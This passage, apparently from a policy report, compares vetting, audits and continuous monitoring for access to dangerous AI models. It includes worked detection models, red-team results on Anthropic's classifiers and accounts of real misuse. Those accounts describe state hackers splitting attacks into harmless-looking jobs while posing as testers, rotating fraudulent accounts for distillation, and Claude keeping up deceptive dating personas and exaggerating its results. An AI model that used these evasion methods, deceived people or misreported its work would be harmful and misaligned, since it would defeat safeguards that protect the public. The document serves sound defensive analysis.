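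Users can lose trusted status without doing anything wrong. OpenAI gave existing individual users until 1 October 2026 to meet its account security rules. Anyone who turns off the required settings, or no longer has a qualifying hardware key, can lose Daybreak approval. To regain it, they must fix the problem, verify their identity again and reapply, and approval is not guaranteed. They keep their ordinary ChatGPT accounts and old conversations.

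Other warning signs are harder to interpret because they could have innocent explanations. Bloomfield and colleagues would flag someone who connects from an unexpected country or suddenly downloads far more data than usual. They also mention suspicious downloads in the week before a researcher leaves an institution. In such cases, a provider could restore normal refusals at once, ask the user what happened, and suspend the account only if the answers are unsatisfactory. This would limit the possible damage without stopping all of an honest user's work.

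Providers also make mistakes. OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process and removed Blue access from the people affected. It apologised and told them to reapply, but did not promise to restore their access. Its support staff can't override a failed verification or explain the checks behind it. Bloomfield and colleagues would give researchers a guaranteed time limit for decisions and a right to appeal to a neutral body. They point to the US National Institutes of Health, where committees can take months to decide who may see genetic data and scientists have complained of arbitrary decisions.

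Approval should also expire. OpenAI's help pages describe several ways to lose Daybreak access but set no general expiry date. Access sometimes ends when a model is withdrawn, as it will when GPT-5.5-Cyber leaves the API on 1 February 2027. Carter and Butchello require a specific project, so approval could also end with the project, when the reason for downloading a level 4 tool no longer applies, although the developer cannot take the copy back.

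American law requires people who work with dangerous pathogens to be rechecked at least every three years, but that interval would be too long for AI. Yearly renewal would be more sensible for high-risk access, with a new decision whenever a user asks for a substantially more dangerous model. Expiry can do harm if a hospital loses its tools during an attack, so the provider should start the renewal early and, if it runs late, allow a short extension under closer monitoring.

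A tier can also become less strict because the risk has changed. OpenAI says it is working to extend reduced refusals on Astra to Blue users. The advocates of differential access would likewise loosen controls on a model once open models could do the same things. In biology, Bloomfield and colleagues would lift restrictions on data about any pathogen that is causing a significant outbreak, because sharing the data quickly could save many lives.

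### Whether tiers favour large institutions

A well-known university can easily show a provider an official email address, a list of publications and a biosafety office. A new laboratory in a poor country may be just as honest but have none of these. Carter and Butchello concede that tests of legitimacy often favour established, well-funded institutions over newer and poorer ones, particularly in the Global South. *MAIAM* also admits that restricting the most powerful systems concentrates their abilities in fewer hands.

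Daybreak has some of these problems. OpenAI doesn't offer it in every region, and individuals have to pay for a plan and a hardware key. Some security researchers say the limits on Blue leave them worse off than attackers who use open models with the safeguards removed, according to TechCrunch reporting relayed by The Vanguard USA. Researchers working alone can't apply for Red to escape those limits, as a large company can.

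Size is also a poor measure of trustworthiness. A bank with 50,000 employees has more people who could misuse a model and more access keys for a thief to steal than a security firm with three. But large institutions have more to lose from a scandal and are easier to sue. A provider should count this in their favour, but it shouldn't treat a famous name as proof that a particular department protects its passwords.

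Some remedies are fairly cheap. One expert whom Carter and Butchello interviewed wanted a person to judge each applicant's evidence, since an automatic check may reject anyone who doesn't fit the usual pattern. Their scheme accepts a reasonable explanation in place of the standard credentials. They also want funders to pay for computing power, because a free download is little use to a laboratory that can't afford to run the model. Bloomfield and colleagues similarly want the American government to fund secure environments that small laboratories could use.

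Hosted access helps more than any of these. If the provider monitors how people use a tool, it can admit users whose credentials would be too weak to let them download it. Continuous monitoring therefore appeals to some people whom vetting would exclude. But not everyone will accept it. Carter and Butchello heard that some scientists hesitate even to give their names, for fear that interest in their research could lead to funding cuts or intimidation.

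Small users would also have to give up more privacy to get access. A large company can afford auditors and a system for holding its own records, so it can ask the provider to store less. A new laboratory would have to let the provider keep its requests, even if its research is just as confidential.

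## How much harm each regime could prevent: a worked model

Choosing a regime for each kind of user depends on guesses about how much harm each regime would prevent. A simple model makes these guesses explicit and shows which matter most. Numbers without a named source are illustrative, so the model is better for comparing regimes than for predicting losses.

Suppose a tester at the security firm starts using its model to attack companies that never hired the firm. The tester sends 20 equally harmful requests a day until the provider finds out and closes the account.

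### How long misuse goes unnoticed

Let the provider audit the firm every A days, and let each audit find the misuse with probability q. If the misuse begins at a random moment between two audits, the next audit is A/2 days away on average. It takes 1/q audits on average to find the misuse, so the provider has to wait for another 1/q − 1 intervals after that first audit. The mean delay is therefore

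A/2 + A(1/q − 1) = A(1/q − 1/2).

With an audit every 90 days and a 50% chance that each one finds the misuse, the delay is 135 days, long enough for 2,700 harmful requests. Auditing twice as often would cut the delay to 67.5 days. Keeping the 90-day schedule but always finding the misuse would cut it to 45 days, so here perfect detection shortens the delay more than doubling the number of audits.

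Now suppose the provider monitors the firm continuously. The tester disguises the requests well, so the classifier flags each one with a probability of only 0.1. On average, the first flag comes at the tenth request, after half a day. If a reviewer needs another day to investigate and close the account, the total delay is 1.5 days, enough time for 30 harmful requests. Because review accounts for most of the delay, halving the review time would save half a day, while doubling the classifier's detection rate would save only a quarter of a day.

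Under light-touch review, the provider waits for a complaint. Suppose there is a 1 in 10 chance that a victim traces the attack to the provider's model and complains after 60 days, and that otherwise the provider never learns of it.

The share of the harm that each regime prevents depends on how long the misuse would have lasted if nobody had stopped it:

| Length of the misuse if nobody stopped it | Light-touch review | Audits every 90 days | Continuous monitoring |
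|---|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 7% | 44% | 99% |
| 30 days | 0% | 8% | 95% |
| 3 days | 0% | 1% | 50% |

The 8%, for example, comes from multiplying the one in three chance that an audit falls within the 30 days, the one in two chance that it finds the misuse, and the half of the harm that, on average, hasn't happened by then. Audits do fairly well against misuse that lasts for months, but prevent very little of the harm from shorter misuse.

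### Harm that takes only five requests

Suppose the tester needs only five answers from the model to cause all the harm. At 20 requests a day, that takes six hours, so a reviewer who needs a day will act too late. The provider can prevent the harm only by blocking flagged requests immediately. All five requests get through with probability 0.9^5, or 59%, so blocking interrupts the attack 41% of the time. To interrupt nine attacks in ten, the classifier would have to catch about 37% of such requests instead of 10%.

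A provider that ran live classifiers under zero data retention would also get the 41%. But that figure rests on the assumption that a blocked tester gives up. If the tester can reword the request and try again, a block delays them by only a few minutes, unless the provider also suspends the account.

An audit would come too late, though the prospect of one might have stopped the tester from trying.

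### When the threat of an audit is enough

The economist Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumed that people commit an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from using their time in another way. For someone who cares only about average gains and losses, and who keeps the proceeds even when caught, an audit deters misuse when

chance of being caught × penalty > gain.

Suppose the firm's log contains 10,000 requests, five of them harmful, and the auditor reads a random sample of 100. The chance that the sample includes at least one harmful request is about 5%, so to deter misuse, the penalty must be more than about 20 times the gain, or $200,000 for a gain of $10,000. The audit would still deter the firm in the earlier example, which stood to lose $1 million. It would not deter a tester who would keep the $10,000 and lose $100,000 if dismissed, because the expected penalty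 is only about $5,000.

In this formula, doubling the chance of being caught has the same effect as doubling the penalty. But Becker showed that people who enjoy risk respond more to the chance of being caught, while those who dislike it respond more to the size of the penalty. He cited studies of seven serious crimes across American states in which the chance of conviction usually had the larger effect. If offenders were indifferent to risk, it would be cheapest to catch very few of them and punish those few severely. A provider can usually do no more than close an account, sue or inform the police, so it has to raise the chance of being caught instead.

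Some users can't be deterred at all. The criminal with a stolen key has nothing to lose, so the left side of the formula is zero. A state-backed group's penalty may be small compared with what it hopes to gain, and its government may also protect it from prosecution. If the secrets it wants are worth $50 million to its government, and replacing a closed account costs $10,000, it will go ahead even if it expects to be caught every time.

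Careless users, by contrast, never weigh a gain against a penalty. An engineer who accidentally publishes an access key gains nothing and makes no decision that the threat of a penalty could influence. A penalty might still persuade the engineer's employer to spend more on protecting its keys.

Blocking a request works equally well against all these people, since it doesn't depend on what they want or fear.

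### Why the timing of audits should be random

The calculation of delay assumed that misuse began at a random moment. *Imperfect Inspection Games* describes such models as usually being about machines that break down, where the damage depends on the time between a failure and its discovery. A random start is a reasonable assumption for machines, but the tester can choose to begin misuse the day after an audit.

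The theory of inspection games treats this problem as a contest between an inspector with a limited number of visits and someone who may want to break the rules between visits. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) describes how the theory began with arms control in the 1960s and spread to subjects such as accounting and pollution.

Suppose the provider can afford one audit a year, in any quarter. If the audit always came in the same quarter, the user could safely misuse the model in the other three. The provider does better by choosing the quarter at random, and *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) gives a formula for the best probabilities in problems of this kind. If the user would lose as much by being caught as they would gain by succeeding, the chance of an audit should be 1 in 5 in the first quarter. If there has been no audit yet, the chance rises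 to 1 in 4 in the second quarter and 1 in 3 in the third, and an audit is certain in the fourth.

The user in this game can count the inspections. If the inspector commits to the random schedule in advance, the user obeys the rules as long as an inspection remains, but has nothing to fear after the last one. A provider should therefore not let a customer know that this year's audits are finished. *Statistical Constraints* (2014) gives an example of a "memoryless" plan, in which the chance of an inspection at any moment doesn't depend on how many have already happened, so a firm can't use yesterday's audit to predict whether there will be another tomorrow.

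Random audit timing helps most when a user can stop the misuse and hide the evidence before the next audit. Suppose the tester misuses the model for 60 days and then falsifies the log so well that no later audit would notice. If audits are exactly 90 days apart, a tester who starts just after one is never caught. If an audit is instead equally likely at any time, however recent the last one, with the same average interval and the same 50% chance of finding ongoing misuse, the chance of catching the tester is 1 − e^(−60 × 0.5/90), or about 28%.

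Fish markets provide some evidence of this behaviour. *Enforcing Regulation Under Illicit Adaptation* (2018) compared ways of enforcing rules on the sale of hake, a fish, by varying the frequency and predictability of market visits. It found that sellers hid fish about 3.5 times as often under frequent, predictable visits as under any other arrangement, because they learned the most about the schedule from those visits. More audits can therefore make evasion easier if the dates are easy to guess.

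Random timing helps less when misuse can't be hidden. In *Unannounced Interim Inspections*, Avenhaus and Krieger (2010) studied nuclear sites where a thorough annual check is sure to find any cheating, so extra visits are meant to find it sooner. In one version of their model, the operator decides in advance when to start cheating. If there is one extra visit on a fixed date, the penalty must be at least half the gain from a full year of undetected cheating to deter it. With the best random timing, a penalty of about 37% of that gain is enough.

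In another version, where the operator can watch for the visit before deciding when to start cheating, the inspector loses nothing by announcing the best date in advance. The tester's case is similar if the misuse runs until somebody finds it. A tester who starts just after a scheduled audit goes undetected for 180 days on average, and the average is the same with memoryless audits at the same average interval. Thoroughness also matters in the second version of the nuclear model. Two extra visits that each miss half of all cheating do no better than one that misses nothing, and the expected time before detection is at most half a year in both cases.

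A fixed schedule does let evaluators compare results over time, an advantage that *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) mentions for audits of AI developers. A provider could keep the schedule and add random checks.

### False alarms

Continuous monitoring detects misuse much sooner than audits do, but when misuse is rare, most of its alarms are false (the base-rate problem), as the ordinary chatbot example showed. Suppose customers send 10 million requests, of which 100 are harmful. A classifier that catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest raises 95 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so fewer than 1% of its alarms are true.

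The classifier here is much better than the one that caught a tenth of the tester's disguised requests. If it also caught only a tenth, it would raise 10 true alarms alongside the 10,000 false ones.

Raising the detection rate from 95% to 100% would add five true alarms. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would remove 9,000 false alarms and raise the share of alarms that are true to nearly 9%.

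Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made the same point about software that detects break-ins. He imagined a small computer network that produces a million log entries a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten entries. Even if the software flagged all 20 of those entries, a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean that only about 2% of alarms were real. At 1 in 100,000, 66% would be real. Axelsson thought that staff who saw mostly false alarms would soon learn to ignore all alarms.

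A provider can put a second check between the classifier and the reviewer. If it keeps 90% of the true alarms and dismisses 99% of the false ones, about 86 true alarms and 100 false ones remain, so nearly half of the alarms the reviewer sees are misuse. However, the two checks together miss about 14 of the 100 harmful requests, compared with 5 for the first alone.

The second check is only this useful if it makes different mistakes from the first. Both may flag a penetration tester's legitimate request as an attack. If the second check dismissed only 80% of the false alarms, 2,000 would remain, and 4% of the remaining alarms would be true. A check that uses other information, such as the client's written permission, is likely to be more useful than another classifier applied to the same text.

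Waiting for more evidence is another kind of second check. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes "waiting-time policies" because acting on every signal is expensive and ignoring them all makes the detector useless. Suppose the provider investigates an account only after three flags in three days. An honest user who sends 20 requests a day, each with a 0.1% chance of a false flag, has about a 1 in 30,000 chance of being investigated. The misbehaving tester, whose requests each have a 10% chance of being flagged, has about a 95% chance.

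This calculation assumes that false flags are independent, but an honest penetration tester may set off several in one afternoon. Waiting for three flags also slows the provider's response, and it would catch the five-request attack less than 1% of the time.

Suppose better vetting cuts harmful requests tenfold, from 100 to 10, while honest customers send as many as before. The provider has prevented 90% of the harm before monitoring starts. But the classifier still raises about 10,000 false alarms and now only 9 or 10 true ones, so the share of alarms that are true falls to about 0.1%. Even after the strong second check, that share is only about 8%.

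Successful vetting therefore makes each alarm less likely to be true and leaves monitoring less harm to prevent. Alarms stay as reliable as before if vetting also shrinks the group of customers in proportion. With a million requests, 10 of them harmful, the share of alarms that are true is the same as at the start, and reviewers have only a tenth as many alarms to read. That favours monitoring a small group with dangerous access over monitoring everybody.

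### When extra oversight pays for itself

Becker counted the cost to society of an offence as the damage it does, plus the cost of catching offenders, plus the cost of punishing them. On that view, the right amount of crime is usually above zero, because preventing the last offence may cost more than the offence. The same reasoning gives a rule for a provider considering closer oversight of one user:

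yearly chance of misuse × damage × extra share prevented > yearly cost of the extra oversight.

The "extra share" is the share of harm the new regime prevents minus the share the old one prevents. In the model, moving from audits to monitoring raises the share prevented from 44% to 99% for misuse that would last 180 days, so 0.5 is a reasonable round figure for the extra share. Suppose the chance of serious misuse is 0.0001 a year and the extra oversight costs $5,000 a year.

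| Damage if misuse happens | Expected damage prevented each year | Worth $5,000? |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $500 | No |
| $100 million | $5,000 | Break-even |
| $1 billion | $50,000 | Yes |

The chance of misuse is the least certain number in this model, because nobody has tracked 10,000 similar customers for a year to see how many cause a disaster. If it were 0.00001, the break-even point would rise to $1 billion. The provider can still use the rule in reverse, to find how likely misuse must be for oversight to be worth its cost. For $1 billion of damage, that chance is 1 in 100,000 a year, and the provider may find it easier to judge whether the real chance is above or below that than to estimate it exactly.

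Cost matters just as much. If software can do most of the extra monitoring for $5 per user a year, the monitoring is worth its cost even when the damage at stake is only $100,000. Only a much larger danger justifies an audit that occupies several people for weeks.

Vetting a user more thoroughly lowers the chance of misuse, so the possible damage must be greater to justify monitoring. Large enough damage still justifies monitoring even when the chance of misuse is very small, as it did for the government institute.

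### What the model leaves out

The model treats every harmful request as equally damaging, although one working attack may do more harm than a thousand failed attempts. It assumes that attackers don't learn from being blocked. It also counts an attack as prevented when the attacker may have switched to a downloadable model, so it probably overstates how much harm monitoring prevents. It leaves out the harm to honest users when false alarms interrupt their work, and the harm that would follow if someone stole the stored requests. Some of the damage, such as deaths, is also hard to measure in dollars.

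The model also favours monitoring heavily by assuming that closing an account ends the misuse. Suppose an attacker works for 1.5 days before each suspension and needs one day to open a new account. The attacker is then active 60% of the time, so monitoring prevents only 40% of the harm. If vetting makes a new account take 30 days to obtain, the attacker is active about 5% of the time. Vetting therefore makes each suspension more effective, though it also leaves fewer attackers for monitoring to catch.

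### A published model of safeguards

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) builds a more detailed model around this delay. It shows how a developer could argue that its protections keep the risk from an AI model below a chosen level. The paper considers novices with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, who must work for at least two weeks to have any chance of causing large-scale harm.

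The expected yearly damage in their model is the number of attempts, times the damage from a successful one, times the average chance that an attempt succeeds. That chance grows with the time a novice spends. Safeguards such as refusals and classifiers don't change what the novice can eventually learn, but they add time for getting round them. If a novice could make r requests in r/Q days without safeguards, and evading the safeguards takes E(r) more days, then

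chance of success after r/Q + E(r) days with safeguards = chance of success after r/Q days without them.

Safeguards reduce the risk because some novices give up. Suppose ten people a year would each spend 60 days on an attack with a 1% chance of causing $1 billion of damage. The expected damage is $100 million a year. If evading the safeguards adds 60 days and half the people give up, the expected damage falls to $50 million. Clymer and colleagues then subtract the damage that people would have done without the AI model. If that is $20 million, the model adds $30 million of expected damage with safeguards, compared with $80 million without safeguards.

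Clymer and colleagues propose measuring the evasion time instead of guessing it. The developer pays skilled testers to extract answers to a set of harmful requests and records how long they take. When a tester would have been banned, the developer tells them so and adds a time penalty, but lets them continue because a real ban would leave them less time to look for weaknesses. A separate team estimates the penalty by trying to get past the identity checks.

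The model helps show how quickly a developer has to respond when safeguards fail. In one simulation, somebody publishes a trick that defeats all the safeguards at once. With the example settings, the risk takes three months to pass the acceptable level, because novices still need time to use what they learn. A developer that could repair the safeguards or restrict access within one month would be fast enough in that case. The model doesn't compare audits with monitoring, and it leaves out the state-backed attackers whom deterrence fails to stop.

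They call this a toy model with highly uncertain numbers and say some of its assumptions are false, though a developer can choose values that err on the side of caution. They also say this kind of argument is hard to make when a few requests are enough to cause serious harm. A one-month response is too slow if an attacker can finish within days, and they leave that problem for future work.

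## What monitoring and audits have caught and missed

Clymer and colleagues want developers to measure their safeguards by paying skilled people to try to get past them. Anthropic has done this with the classifiers meant to stop its models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Because the testers know what they tried, they can count both the attempts that were blocked and the ones that got through. A provider describing real misuse can count only the cases it found.

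### Tests of Anthropic's classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the first version of these safeguards. Anthropic wrote rules defining harmful and acceptable content and used them to generate training examples for two classifiers. One checked what the user wrote, and the other checked the model's answer as it appeared. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the classifiers raised computing costs by 23.7% and refusals of harmless questions by 0.38 percentage points. Participants in a contest that offered rewards found one "universal jailbreak", a method that gets past the safeguards on most questions in a field.

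*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a cheaper successor. An answer can look harmless to someone who hasn't seen the question, so the new classifier scores the two together. To save money, it scores only the exchanges that a much cheaper check flags as suspicious, about 5.5% of real traffic. This check, called a "linear probe", computes a weighted sum of the activations that the main model already produces as it writes. It averages the result over neighbouring words so that one odd word doesn't set it off. If the average is high enough, the classifier scores the exchange too, and the system combines the two scores.

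Combining the probe with the classifier works partly because they make different mistakes. On attempted attacks, the probe's scores agreed less closely with the classifier's than the scores of two separate classifiers agreed with each other. OpenAI also runs a check that takes little compute before one that takes more, but its first check looks for a sensitive topic, such as biology, while Anthropic's looks for signs of an attack.

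Anthropic paid testers to look for a single method that would make a model answer eight weapons-related questions. Cunningham and colleagues counted a method as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it produced more than five answers that were at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's. Testers made about 198,000 attempts on the final version over an estimated 1,736 hours. They found one such vulnerability, which took 30 hours to discover, and no method that worked on all eight questions.

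| Version | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Real requests refused | Computing cost of the safeguards (earlier version = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version, with separate checks on question and answer | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier for question and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
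| Final version: probe, then a classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The clearest improvement is in cost. The final version adds less than 1% to the cost of running a model, down from about 24% for the earlier version, so cost is no longer much of a reason not to check every request.

The final version refused about 1 in 2,000 real requests when Anthropic tried it on a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, starting in December 2025. That rate is about a third lower than the earlier version's in the same comparison, but slightly higher than those of the two versions in between. It is an average over all users, and a biologist can probably expect more refusals than a student who summarises essays, because the probe flagged harmless scientific questions more often than the separate classifiers did.

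The evidence that the final version stops more attacks is weaker. At the earlier version's failure rate, testers would have found between three and four vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 attempts. If the attempts were independent, testers would have found one or none by chance about 12% of the time. Anthropic also changed the rewards, the questions and the models it was protecting.

A tester may make thousands of attempts while developing one method, so one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts doesn't mean that the classifiers stop all but 1 attack in 198,000. A better guide is a set of about 7,000 recorded exchanges from testers whose work Anthropic had not used in training. About 1.4% of these attacks succeeded against the probe alone, and fewer succeeded against the probe and a classifier together. But recorded attacks can't adapt to a refusal as a real attacker would. Determined users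 can evade monitors, and expert testers outside the paid programme found universal jailbreaks for the version with two classifiers, though they needed a lot of effort and automated tools.

These results cover weapons of mass destruction, not hacking or fraud. They also concern forbidden answers, so they show little about whether a provider would notice a campaign made up of requests it allows.

### Classifiers and working biologists

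The testers wanted answers that Anthropic had already decided to forbid. Scientists' requests are often less clear-cut, as five cases that Anthropic described in September 2026 show.

In May 2026 a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for a project to find mutations that would help chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, spread and escape the immune system. The work was to take place at a military institute. Investigators traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. In another case, the classifiers on stronger models limited a bird-flu researcher to two of Anthropic's weakest models. The researcher exchanged thousands of messages with them over several weeks, mostly for what Anthropic calls clerical assistance.

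The classifiers did little to stop the other three. Opus 5 drafted an entire grant application for one of them in about an hour, on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. The project was meant to find genes whose removal weakens a virus, but the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one. The other two worked on venoms and toxins largely without interruption. Anthropic had built the classifiers to keep novices away from known weapons, but these researchers were studying new compounds that might become either medicines or poisons.

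Anthropic doesn't claim that any of these scientists meant harm, and blocking them all might have delayed useful medical research. It concludes that a classifier can't reliably identify a user's intent in work this technical, so providers also need to know who the user is and keep some records. A classifier can therefore do very well against paid testers and still let through much of the work that worries the company most.

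### An espionage campaign run through Claude

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a hacking campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002, which it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Investigators confirmed a handful of break-ins.

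The operators told Claude they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. Their software split each attack into small technical jobs, each of which looked legitimate by itself, and gave them to separate copies of Claude. People chose the targets and approved the main steps. Claude did an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work, at times carrying out several operations a second. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the work.

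The sustained activity eventually triggered detection. This is fairly direct evidence for looking at many requests together, because Claude had accepted the jobs one at a time. But Anthropic doesn't say when the campaign started, so outsiders can't tell whether detection took days or months.

Anthropic then investigated for ten days and banned accounts as it identified them. By that time the group had stolen passwords and copied data. In one example it had also created a hidden account on the victim's system, and there is evidence that it passed its access to other teams. Banning a Claude account can prevent new attacks, but it doesn't remove hidden accounts from victims' networks, so attacks already under way can continue.

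Claude's mistakes also held the group back. It often exaggerated what it had found and sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results. Newer models presumably make fewer such mistakes.

A fraud that Anthropic uncovered in April 2026 was even harder to recognise from single exchanges. A China-based studio used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on a network of over 20 dating apps, which it advertised as fully human. In two weeks, these characters talked to at least 25,000 real people. The studio's instructions read like those of an ordinary role-play service, and no single exchange revealed the deception or how the studio made money from it. Claude stayed in character in effectively all the exchanges Anthropic sampled.

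### Copying models through false accounts

Distillation should be easier to notice than espionage, because copying a model requires so many of its answers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) points out that a single prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst looks ordinary, but tens of thousands of variations on it from hundreds of coordinated accounts stand out.

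By September Anthropic had accused seven Chinese companies of campaigns since February. The main counts from its two reports are as follows:

| Company | Period | Exchanges counted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Before 23 February 2026 | Over 150,000 |
| Moonshot | Before 23 February 2026 | Over 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | Before 23 February 2026 | Over 13 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April 2026 | Over 400,000 |
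| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July 2026 | Over 23 million |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July 2026 | Over 3.4 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | Over 12.1 million |

Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training, early enough to see the company redirect nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of that Claude model's release. But Anthropic's threshold for a successful copying attack is roughly 10,000 transcripts, and every campaign in the table far exceeded it. Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day, enough to pass 10,000 in about five minutes.

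Alibaba's campaign also shows roughly how long detection took. Reuters' *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* describes a letter of 10 June in which Anthropic counted more than 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. Anthropic therefore knew of the campaign within seven weeks of the start date it gave. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment. If this count and Anthropic's later count of 151 million measure the same thing, at least 120 million exchanges either came after 5 June, around the time Anthropic reported the campaign, or were missed in the first count. In either case, the counts don't suggest that Anthropic brought the campaign under control soon after detecting it.

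When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. The biology platform that Anthropic banned in May was also back within days. Suspensions achieve much less when new accounts are easy to get, as the worked model predicted.

Live safeguards sometimes did better. Z.ai tried to collect answers about hacking from Fable and gave up because the safeguards were spoiling its results. Its employees turned to Opus 4.6 and another American company's model, whose safeguards they thought were weaker.

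### The cases nobody finds

Providers decide which of their successes to publish, and Anthropic describes its published cases as the most notable and novel ones, not as typical misuse. Anthropic has also analysed 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, but the number of bans doesn't show how much misuse it missed. The company would have caught nearly all of the accounts responsible if there were 900, but fewer than 1% if there were 90,000. A rise in bans could likewise mean either better detection or more misuse.

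A provider could estimate the total number of misused accounts by searching for them with two independent methods. Suppose classifiers find 60 misused accounts and a separate investigation finds 40, including 20 that the classifiers had already found. The classifiers found half of the accounts in the second search, so perhaps they find half of all misused accounts. That would make about 120 in total, including 40 that both methods missed. The estimate would be too low if the same careful users escaped both searches, which seems likely.

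### Audited roads in Indonesia

In something close to an audit, Anthropic reviewed 30 days of past activity associated with hostile state institutions and found roughly 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, though some could have had dangerous uses. This count, too, includes only what the company found. Field experiments outside AI offer stronger evidence about audits, because the researchers measured wrongdoing separately and chose at random who would face extra scrutiny.

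Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, studied 608 Indonesian villages that were about to use public money to surface a dirt road. He randomly selected some of them to be told, before construction began, that the central government's audit agency would audit their project. The others had the usual chance of being audited, about 4%. After the roads were finished, engineers dug samples out of them, and surveyors checked local prices and asked villagers what wages they had received. Olken compared the resulting estimate of each road's cost with the village's reported spending.

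On average, about 24% of the spending was missing. The near-certainty of an audit reduced the missing share by about 8 percentage points, but almost 20% was still missing in the villages that faced one. Auditors mostly found faulty procedures and seldom proof of theft. Prosecutions were rare, and the more important penalty was that auditors read their findings aloud at a village meeting. Project officials in the villages facing audits also gave more jobs to their relatives, perhaps because this was a safer way to profit.

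Olken also tested an approach closer to light-touch review, which relies on other people to report problems. In some villages his team distributed hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials accounted for the money, and in some of these villages it added anonymous comment forms. The invitations raised attendance by about 40%, but the average effect on missing spending was small and could have been due to chance.

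Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020), in *Monitoring Corruption*, built on the same experiment and found that public involvement did greatly reduce missing spending in villages without an audit, but the effect disappeared in villages with one. They argue that people do less to check on officials when they expect the government to do it. Similarly, a tester at the security firm might be less likely to report a colleague if an auditor was due next month.

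### Pollution auditors and inspectors in India

An audit is of little use if the auditor lies. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, where some factories have to hire and pay a private auditor every year. Auditors often charged less than it would have cost to measure pollution, which suggests they didn't always measure it. In 29% of ordinary audits, they falsely reported a reading below the legal limit.

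The experiment covered 473 factories over two years. For a randomly chosen half, the researchers assigned the auditors at random and paid them from a common fund, at a fixed rate that covered the cost of the work. Each audit had a 20% chance of being checked by an independent agency, which made unannounced visits to repeat some of the auditor's measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

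False reports of compliance became 80% less likely, and pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings typically vary). Most of the reduction in pollution came from the factories with the highest readings. Auditors who worked in both halves of the experiment reported more honestly at the factories under the new rules, so the improvement didn't come only from finding better auditors. The researchers introduced the changes together, so they can't say how much each one contributed.

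Extra inspections can also go to the wrong places. In another experiment, described in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues doubled the inspection rate at some Indian plants and assigned the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly. When the regulator chose which plants to visit, half of them had fewer than one inspection a year, while those it expected to be dirtiest might have ten. Duflo and colleagues estimated from simulations that the inspections the regulator chose cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones would have. They also found that the regulator had poor information about pollution and that better monitoring would reduce emissions.

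This result is compatible with the case for surprise audits, because a provider can choose which users to audit according to risk and still keep the date random. But to choose well, it needs some idea of what its users are doing, which monitoring can provide. A provider that relied on audits alone would lack that information, much like a regulator with no pollution readings.

### What carries over to AI users

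The Gujarat result on honesty probably carries over best, since it is more about auditors than factories. An auditor hired and paid by the security firm has the same reason to please the client as the auditors in Gujarat had. The provider could instead assign the auditor, pay them from a fund that all audited customers contribute to, and have someone else repeat a sample of the work.

That last step is harder with AI, because a request to a model leaves nothing to examine unless somebody stored it. Engineers could dig up a finished road to check how much material the village had used. If only the firm keeps a log of requests, a second auditor has to work from the same log as the first.

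The villages and factories in the experiments also stay in one place, so auditors can find them again. The people behind the banned biology platform were soon using accounts under new identities, and auditors can't inspect a customer whose identity is false. The experiments' results therefore apply to established institutions that want to keep their access, and hardly at all to thieves or companies with thousands of false accounts.

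The value of a partial reduction also depends on the kind of harm. Olken's audits cut the missing money by between a quarter and a third, which is a good result for a road budget. The same reduction would be much less reassuring if the harm were help with a pathogen, because one success might do most of the damage.

### An experiment that could compare the regimes

None of these tests, cases or experiments compares all three regimes on the same kind of AI user. A provider could take several hundred vetted organisations with similar access and randomly assign each to continuous monitoring, periodic audits or light-touch review for a year. Everyone in an organisation would have to be in the same group, because colleagues would soon find out if they were being treated differently. Olken assigned audits to whole subdistricts for a similar reason. Live classifiers would have to block the most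 dangerous requests in every group, since removing that protection for an experiment would be wrong.

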